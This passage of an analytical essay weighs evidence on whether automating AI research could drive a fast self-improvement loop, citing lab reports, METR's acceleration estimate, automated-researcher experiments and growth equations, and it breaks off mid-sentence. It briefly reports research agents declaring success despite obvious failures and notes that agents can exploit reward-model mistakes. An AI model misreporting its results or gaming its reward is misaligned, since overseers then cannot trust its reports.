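Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from using more computing. On that assumption, if computing stopped growing and software progress became 30 times faster, overall progress would be 15 times as fast as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, software progress would only double in speed, which would offset the lost growth in computing but leave overall progress no faster than it is now. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are too uncertain to show which case is closer to the truth.

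## The view that self-improvement becomes general as research is automated task by task

Yudkowsky and Hall expect the loop to take off once a system is general enough, while Hanson, Chollet and Lambert expect a shortage of some input to keep holding it back. Other writers think the loop could become general without crossing any threshold. They treat AI research as a collection of tasks, some of which AI already does. Each task AI takes over helps the next model arrive sooner or turn out better, and that model can take over more. When one task holds up the rest, developers have a strong reason to automate it next.

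### From Christiano to Favaro and Clark

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an early case for this view in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He argued that somebody will probably build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anybody builds one that is great at it. The mediocre one would already be worth using, so research would speed up before the great one existed.

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees seems to count against this view, because a fairly small change in the brain apparently made humans capable of far more. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so we shouldn't expect it to have produced animals that were moderately good at it. Engineers do aim to make AI useful, and a company that could sell a slightly useful AI would not wait for a very useful one.

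Christiano still expected rapid change. He called a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than 20 years.

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of argument into a model with a feedback loop:

1. A developer trains a more capable model, which can do some tasks that earlier models could not.
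2. Some of these tasks belong to AI research and chip design, so both go faster.
3. Better algorithms and chips, along with growing investment, make the next training run more effective.
4. The resulting model can do more tasks, including harder ones.

The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrated the start of this process with a programming tool that "does 1% of the work" of creating a new AI, so the next product arrives a little sooner. Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years, but it depends heavily on how much more training the hardest tasks need than the easier ones, which nobody knows.

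In *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026), Favaro and Clark updated the argument with data from inside a laboratory. They think the evidence points to a stage short of full autonomy, in which AI does most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. They argue that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. An AI that did only this routine work would therefore be doing most of the work that advances the field.

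Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a similar argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have suddenly become good at, where great persistence turns up many easy gains that people missed.

Automating one task can move the bottleneck to another. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, people could not review it fast enough, so the company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, which suggests that automation has eased the review bottleneck but not removed it.

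### Who does which part of the research

Measuring how far automation has gone requires a list of the tasks. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI and named after an American database that breaks occupations into tasks, provides one. It lists more than sixty tasks in six groups that follow the research cycle, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). OpenAI has since used the groups to classify what its agents do, and Anthropic has used the scale.

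The table combines what the two companies have published about each step.

| Step | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Very little high-level planning | Set the research priorities |
| Design an experiment | Proposes hypotheses and designs tests within a given problem | Choose the problem and the measure of success |
| Write the code | Writes most of it | Set the goals and review the changes |
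| Run the experiment | Watches runs and finds faults | Step in when an agent goes wrong |
| Interpret the results | Analyses data and suggests a next step | Judge which results to trust |
| Decide what to do next | Offers suggestions | Decide whether to scale up, stop or release |

AI has taken over the middle of the research cycle much faster than the two ends. For example, when a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little other help. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams noticed that fewer researchers were coming to their help sessions for broken experiments, and one team stopped holding its sessions.

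The strongest evidence that AI can design experiments comes from a safety project at Anthropic in April 2026, which tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. A team of Claude agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

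The result is impressive, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a fixed evaluator, as in a game. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The interpretation step is harder to assess, though Claude can sometimes suggest a better next step than the one a researcher took, mostly where the researcher had made a poor choice.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

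Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that the company can attribute to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share slightly, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

But the share of code is a poor measure of the speed of research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job for that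 long, so it did not save four years of work.

Staff estimates of their own productivity have risen even faster than code output. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model estimated that they produced around 12 times as much on average, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

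People are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had increased that time by 19 percent. The tools are much better now, so the trial isn't a measure of how much they currently help, but it shows that an estimate can get even the direction of the effect wrong. METR (2026) gave little weight to a similar staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and question framing.

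A speed test that Anthropic repeats with each model avoids that problem. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

This is good evidence that the models improved at the task, but the number 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, where people had already spent two years removing inefficiencies, Claude Opus 4.8 could add only about 1.5 percent. The two tests used different models, budgets and code, but the contrast suggests that AI's contribution to a real training run depends a good deal on how much inefficiency the developer's engineers have not already removed.

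Anthropic introduced a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index, in September 2026, using Epoch's scale. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none reached level 5, full autonomy.

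Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to produce these figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If Claude tends to overstate its own role, both steps could contain the same error.

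The jump from under 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change. A task counts as led by AI only once it reaches level 4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work past it. That quarter may account for less than a quarter of the progress, since people may still lead the tasks that matter most.

### OpenAI's research intern

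OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as a day spent on a successful one. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a great deal too.

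OpenAI's more informative figures show that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of various lengths. But a researcher had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which includes human direction, but it is far from a system that researchers can leave alone for days.

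The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical about the same data. His September article, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat. By November OpenAI had published a longer series, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes much slower improvement than forecasts had suggested. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates of these task lengths based on general benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

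Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark result as a measure of research ability. But an agent can save time even if its reliability is well below 80 percent. If a task takes a researcher eight hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, an agent that succeeds half the time saves three and a half hours on average. The saving shrinks if failures are hard to spot, and the work still needs a researcher. Agents' unreliability on longer tasks is therefore a serious obstacle to full autonomy but a smaller one to the gradual speedup that Christiano and Davidson described.

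### Whether development has become faster

Automating research tasks accelerates self-improvement only if it produces better models sooner. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, still claimed only that the speedup was at least 1.5 times.

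METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and interviews with researchers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

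The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

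METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff said that AI mostly helped people do research rather than making important contributions on its own, which is what we would expect if research is being automated task by task.

The result is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

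Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing the causes of the speedup could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

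Critics accept that Anthropic has accelerated but dispute the cause. Naam thinks much of the gain came from catching up with competitors. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the gain, and that each unit of progress has become more expensive. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully address their argument, because laboratories also spend on staff, data and experiments. It seems likely that Anthropic really has accelerated with some help from AI, but METR's figure of 80 percent is a guess.

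Even if METR is right, the company's pace of progress only doubled, while its employees thought their own productivity had risen 12-fold. The employees probably exaggerated, which would explain some of the gap. The rest could exist even if they were right, because progress also depends on computing power, which more labour doesn't supply.

### Whether gains compound while people set the direction

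Favaro and Clark argue that AI's acceleration of research will compound even if Claude never acquires good research judgement. They estimate that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If Claude does the rest, each person can spend most of their time on direction and steer far more research than before.

An example shows how much this depends on the percentage. Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, including two spent choosing the question and judging the results. Each new generation of models halves the time spent on the other work but never reduces those two hours. The table compares this with a project in which these tasks take eight of the 40 hours.

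| Generations of better models | Projects a week if direction takes 2 hours | Projects a week if direction takes 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 4 |
| Limit | 20 | 5 |

With two hours of direction, the fourth generation still raises output by 54 percent, so the researcher would see something close to compound growth for years. With eight hours of direction, it raises output by only 20 percent. Growth eventually stops in both cases, as Amdahl's law implies. Favaro and Clark are right that a large acceleration doesn't require AI to have good judgement, but the acceleration can't keep compounding unless the human part of each project keeps shrinking.

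Setting the direction of research seems to have taken a small part of researchers' time in the past. Researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 said that forming hypotheses was quick and implementing them was slow, though they considered both crucial. But agents add a new task, because people have to check their work. If a researcher spends two hours choosing a question and another six checking the agents' work, they are in the right-hand column. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

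Twenty projects would also bring less than twenty times the progress, because they would need about twenty times as much computing power for experiments, and the researcher's twentieth-best idea is probably much worse than the best. But a better model might help the researcher direct more work in each hour, for instance by summarising results so clearly that a decision takes ten minutes instead of an hour. It might also do some of the directing, though Favaro and Clark say it is unclear whether today's training methods can give a model that kind of judgement.

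Neither Favaro and Clark's report nor OpenAI's gives the number of hours people spend directing and checking each experiment. That number would be more useful than the share of code that AI writes. If the hours per experiment fall with each new model, the gains can keep compounding for longer. If they stay the same while the number of experiments rises, researchers will eventually have no time to direct more.

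## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgement

A self-improvement loop gets better at whatever its evaluator rewards. AlphaGo Zero got stronger because the rules of Go determine who won, and today's agents improve most where a test or a timer can score the result. No such score exists for research judgement, the skill of choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and dropping dead ends. If AI doesn't acquire this skill, people will have to keep supplying it. AI might acquire it as a side effect of training on checkable tasks. If not, someone would have to build an evaluator good enough to train judgement directly.

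### What a closed loop needs

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Schaul of Google DeepMind asks how far an AI system could improve without new information from outside. Schaul compares such a system to a circle of philosophers who talk for thousands of years and never go out to look at the world.

In Schaul's account, a system can master any ability if it meets three conditions. First, it needs informative feedback that stays in line with what people outside the system want. Second, it has to keep producing experience that covers everything those people care about, because feedback can't reward a good idea that never comes up. Third, it needs enough computing power and memory, which Schaul sets aside as a practical matter.

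Schaul's example is a system that does mathematics, with a proof checker, a list of statements to prove and a growing store of smaller results. The agent earns a point for each new proof and might learn to break hard statements into reusable parts. Eventually it might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem and the only result that people outside the system are waiting for. The points are a safe stand-in for what those people want because the checker accepts only valid proofs. Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

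He found that none of the training methods in use in 2024 was good enough for language in general. Predicting the next word of existing text gives a reliable score, but a good prediction isn't the same as a useful answer. People can say which answers they prefer, but then the system is no longer closed. A reward model, a network trained to imitate people's preferences, closes the system again, but an agent can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

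Schaul proposes that the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A critic would then only need to decide which games are worth playing, and could do so after seeing what the agent had learned from them. This is easier than scoring every answer, but it still takes judgement, much like deciding which research problems are worth pursuing. Schaul acknowledges that this choice has no well-defined feedback of its own. His optimistic conclusion, that only resources would limit such a system, depends on solving that problem.

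### How the loop can speed up while broad capabilities slow down

Cunningham and colleagues model what happens if improvement doesn't spread evenly. They divide an AI system's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Better algorithms improve both kinds, but only the narrow ones help to find the next algorithms, so the self-improvement loop can run without the broad ones.

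Suppose algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level, doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Suppose also that the first doubling raises broad capabilities by 10 percent, and each later one by four-fifths as much as the one before.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes | Gain in broad capabilities | Gain per year |
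|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 10.8 | 8% | 8.9% |
| 3rd | 9.7 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 4th | 8.7 | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| 5th | 7.9 | 4.1% | 6.2% |

Efficiency is accelerating, yet broad capabilities grow more slowly each year. For them to accelerate too, efficiency must speed up faster than its effect on them fades. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*₁) · ε(*C*₁, *A*) + d log ε(*C*₂, *A*)/d log *A* > 1

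Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* is the rate at which it improves, *C*₁ is narrow capability and *C*₂ is broad capability. Each ε(*X*, *Y*) is an elasticity, the percentage change in *X* when *Y* rises by 1 percent. The first term measures how past progress affects the ease of further progress, and the second measures the feedback through narrow capabilities. If these two add up to more than 1, efficiency accelerates. The last term measures how the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. In the example, the first two terms add up to about 1.15 and the last is about −0.32. The total is 0.83, which is less than 1, so broad capabilities slow down.

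The last term could be negative if scaling up current methods were enough to beat people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of data held back other practical skills. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They concede that their division is too simple, because a "narrow" acceleration might include everything that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and coding, and the gains might later spread to other work.

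Research judgement may or may not be one of the narrow capabilities the self-improvement loop needs. If finding better algorithms requires it, a lack of it would slow the loop. If not, efficiency could keep accelerating while the system remained a poor judge of most other things.

### Two tests of transfer

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is the most direct test of whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Using small models, it varied the practice tasks and the type of reward separately. Gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on either, and practice on chat prompts scored by a reward model improved these skills nearly as much as practice on mathematics problems with checked answers. But gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and they were larger when the practice prompts were more open-ended. When the reward came from a program that checked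 answers, these gains levelled off whatever the prompts were.

So training on open-ended work helped with checkable work much more than the reverse, but a self-improvement loop that depends on checkable tasks needs gains to carry over in the weaker direction. The result may not hold for larger models that work for days. The models tested gave single replies without extended reasoning, and writing a good reply to a chat prompt is very different from directing a research project.

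Anthropic tested something closer to research judgement. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

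Because the test deliberately included only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, the improvement over five months is the informative result. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher would need judgement to tell which kind of moment it was before relying on the model's advice. The judge also saw only where the researcher's choice had led, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions, some of which might also have led to detours.

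In Anthropic's report, Favaro and Clark suggest that research taste may be a skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026, though a Claude model again judged the results. These trends are evidence that models are getting better at loosely defined work, but they don't show that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement.

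### Research with a score to raise

In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two researchers closed only 23 percent. The project used a reliable score to measure progress. A strong model trains on a weak model's imperfect labels, and the score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance and the level the strong model would reach with correct labels. If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong one could reach 80 percent with correct labels, a method that gets it to 75 percent has closed three-quarters of the gap.

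Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the two researchers spent their week tuning four published methods. The nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared their findings on a forum. They could submit results to the scorer as often as they liked, so the test data partly served as practice data.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people gave the agents a little direction by assigning each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still closed almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Detailed instructions about how to work made the results worse, because the agents did better when they could try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

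The methods transferred unevenly. The best one, developed on a chat task, closed 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The second-best closed 75 percent in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. They tried only one method, so this isn't strong evidence that the agents' ideas fail at scale, but the earlier success came on a strong model with only four billion parameters.

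Anthropic concludes that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. That is probably right for this problem, where a training run took less than two hours and bad ideas quickly showed up in the score. Having many ideas would help much less if each experiment took a month, or if nobody could tell which of a thousand results mattered. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation". Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 454* that the "true question" is when machines will be able to propose good research directions, because people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction.

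A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, offers better evidence of transfer. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept one more hidden. The agents' top method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the hidden score. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

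Yueh-Han and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one. This comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, the team started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 from whatever the agents chose, and the two sets of runs did about equally well. On problems like these, human direction seems to add little once the benchmarks exist.

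But people had chosen the benchmarks, and that choice mattered because the improvement didn't carry over to the hidden test when the agents tried to raise the score on only one benchmark. The benchmarks may also miss part of what people care about. Anthropic cautions that nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Research without a score

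Agents have done much worse when nothing could score their progress automatically. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a system of six language-model agents attempt four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the research. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at an experimental conference requiring AI systems as first authors. Recurring problems included weak taste in designing experiments and a tendency to declare success despite obvious failures.

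*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test. Agents worked on a central question from each of two papers, which were unpublished so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers graded the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for experiments.

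The agents handled all the research engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The researchers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents went wrong after experiments failed. The agent working on tables of data considered six approaches to building a detector and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of artificial data. It used the remaining time, more than 100 hours, for a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

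An AI reviewer also warned the agents repeatedly. It saw only the finished drafts, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims rather than changing strategy. Lim and colleagues' post-training agents were just as reluctant to change strategy.

The study can't establish how often agents fail in this way, because it covered only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the AI reviewer rejected the drafts too. The instructions required the agents to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results instead of giving up. A rerun of one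 question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced most of the same failures, although this agent did find a suitable real dataset.

A more serious limitation is that Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had restricted its use for frontier AI research. Stronger models have come out since. In trial runs, Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers without extended reasoning, so some of these failures may become less severe as models improve.

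In a newer experiment, agents also chose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports reviews of the five resulting papers by two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder. They gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. So the papers were mostly sound, but the agents had chosen questions whose answers taught the reviewers little. No human experts reviewed the papers, so the marks are only a rough guide.

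*Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that a bad paper can come from a poor idea or poor execution. Its benchmark separates the two by giving agents a research direction from an earlier paper's author. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had good ideas and could run the experiments, but they gave up too early on promising approaches and too late on bad ones.

In Anthropic's next-step test, models often noticed better options than the researcher had chosen, but they were assessing someone else's project. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were assessing their own, and their context was already full of reasons for the current plan. Models may be better at judging research than at doing it, as people often are, which would explain the apparent conflict between the two results.

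### Building an evaluator for judgement

If models can judge research better than they do it, their judgements could serve as a reward in training. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress. But their evidence comes from only two papers, both bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Training an agent with a reviewer like that would teach it to write papers the reviewer likes, whether or not the research is good.

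*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) shows how such training can go wrong with writing, which is also hard to check. Training a language model against a reward model that had learned to recognise expert writing distorted simple features such as sentence length and the number of semicolons. Adding rules in code moved these features back towards human writing. Rules can fix faults that people can name and count, but it's hard to imagine a rule that detects an uninteresting research question. Such a reward is also limited by the expertise of the people whose ratings it learns from, because non-experts can't certify expert work.

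Developers can instead turn more of research into tasks with a score. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes training environments based on published papers, in which a model scores higher for a faster program or a more accurate numerical method. These tasks still need careful checking, because a task that no agent solves may be hard or may have a broken checker. In the most common fault, the reference solution and the checker derived the answer in the same way, so any mistake they shared made the wrong answer pass and every correct one fail. A model trained on such a task would learn the mistake.

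Training is also harder when tasks are long. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that training on long tasks tends to stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to verify. AlphaGo Zero got a clear result at the end of every game, whereas a research project may take weeks to produce a single uncertain judgement of whether it succeeded.

The weak-supervision project might help here because it studied how to train a strong model with an imperfect judge. Anthropic suggests that a method that worked across many fields could train models to evaluate work that is hard to check, such as research plans. Progress on a problem with a clear score would then produce an evaluator for problems without one. This is perhaps the most promising route from checkable tasks to judgement, but it needs methods that work reliably on full-size models, and the one trial on such a model found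 no clear gain.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Companies train their leading models on both checkable and open-ended work, so it's unclear which kind of training improves a new model's judgement. Researchers could test this with three copies of the same model. The first would get extra training only on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, coding and speeding up training runs. The second would use the same computing power to train on open-ended work scored by a reward model, and the third would get no extra training. Each copy would then work on the same unpublished research questions, and experts would grade the papers without knowing which copy or person wrote them.

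The experiment would need far more than two questions, because expert grades vary so much. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

If the first copy's research grades kept rising as it trained on more checkable tasks, the gains would be carrying over to judgement, and a loop could get better at choosing its own direction without a new evaluator. If its mathematics and coding scores rose while its research grades stayed flat, the loop would still depend on people for direction. If only the second copy improved, progress would depend on how good the reward model was and how long it stayed reliable during training.

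Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with a leading model, and giving every copy six days per question would be expensive. A test of early-stage judgement, such as *rTaste* (2026), could give a cheaper first indication. It would need to include decisions made after an experiment fails, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents began with sensible plans and went wrong later.

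## Whether the loop is strong and fast enough to accelerate itself

Even if AI could do every task in AI research as well as people do, including those that take judgement, its progress might still slow down, because each improvement uses up a good idea and leaves harder ones. The loop accelerates only if better AI speeds up research more than the harder ideas slow it down. Recent estimates put the two effects close to equal, and the data are too poor to show which is larger. Even a strong loop can be slow if each turn takes a long time.

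### How more AI researchers offset harder ideas

Most models of the loop use the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

where *A* is usually algorithmic efficiency and *k* sets the overall speed. It is the same equation that cast doubt on Yudkowsky's claim that a loop must stall or take off, with the exponent now written as *r*. Percentage growth slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1 and speeds up above 1. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first one takes a year.

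| Doubling of efficiency | Months if *r* = 0.8 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |

In the last column, the times never add up to more than about 93 months, however many doublings there are, so the equation reaches infinity in less than eight years.

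To see what determines *r*, economists start from an equation for research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 74 percent. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, the same team's percentage rate of progress falls by about a third every time efficiency doubles. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows whenever β is above zero.

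Now suppose AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers depends on the available computing power, *C*, and on how efficiently it runs them, so *L* = *CA*. Jones's equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

and *r* is 1 + λ − β. With computing power fixed, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. In the example, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. They raise the pace by 74 percent, the harder ideas cut it by a third, and progress ends up 15 percent faster. If β were 1 instead of 0.6, each doubling would leave progress 13 percent slower.

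As Ord points out, this models an explosion in labour, since it adds AI researchers without making any of them smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent. But the equation omits experimental compute, and a shortage of it could make the model too optimistic.

### The condition when people still do part of the work

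AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that applies at any stage of automation. They follow a small gain in algorithmic efficiency around the loop. It makes the next model more capable, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces a further gain in efficiency. With human labour and computing power fixed, efficiency accelerates if

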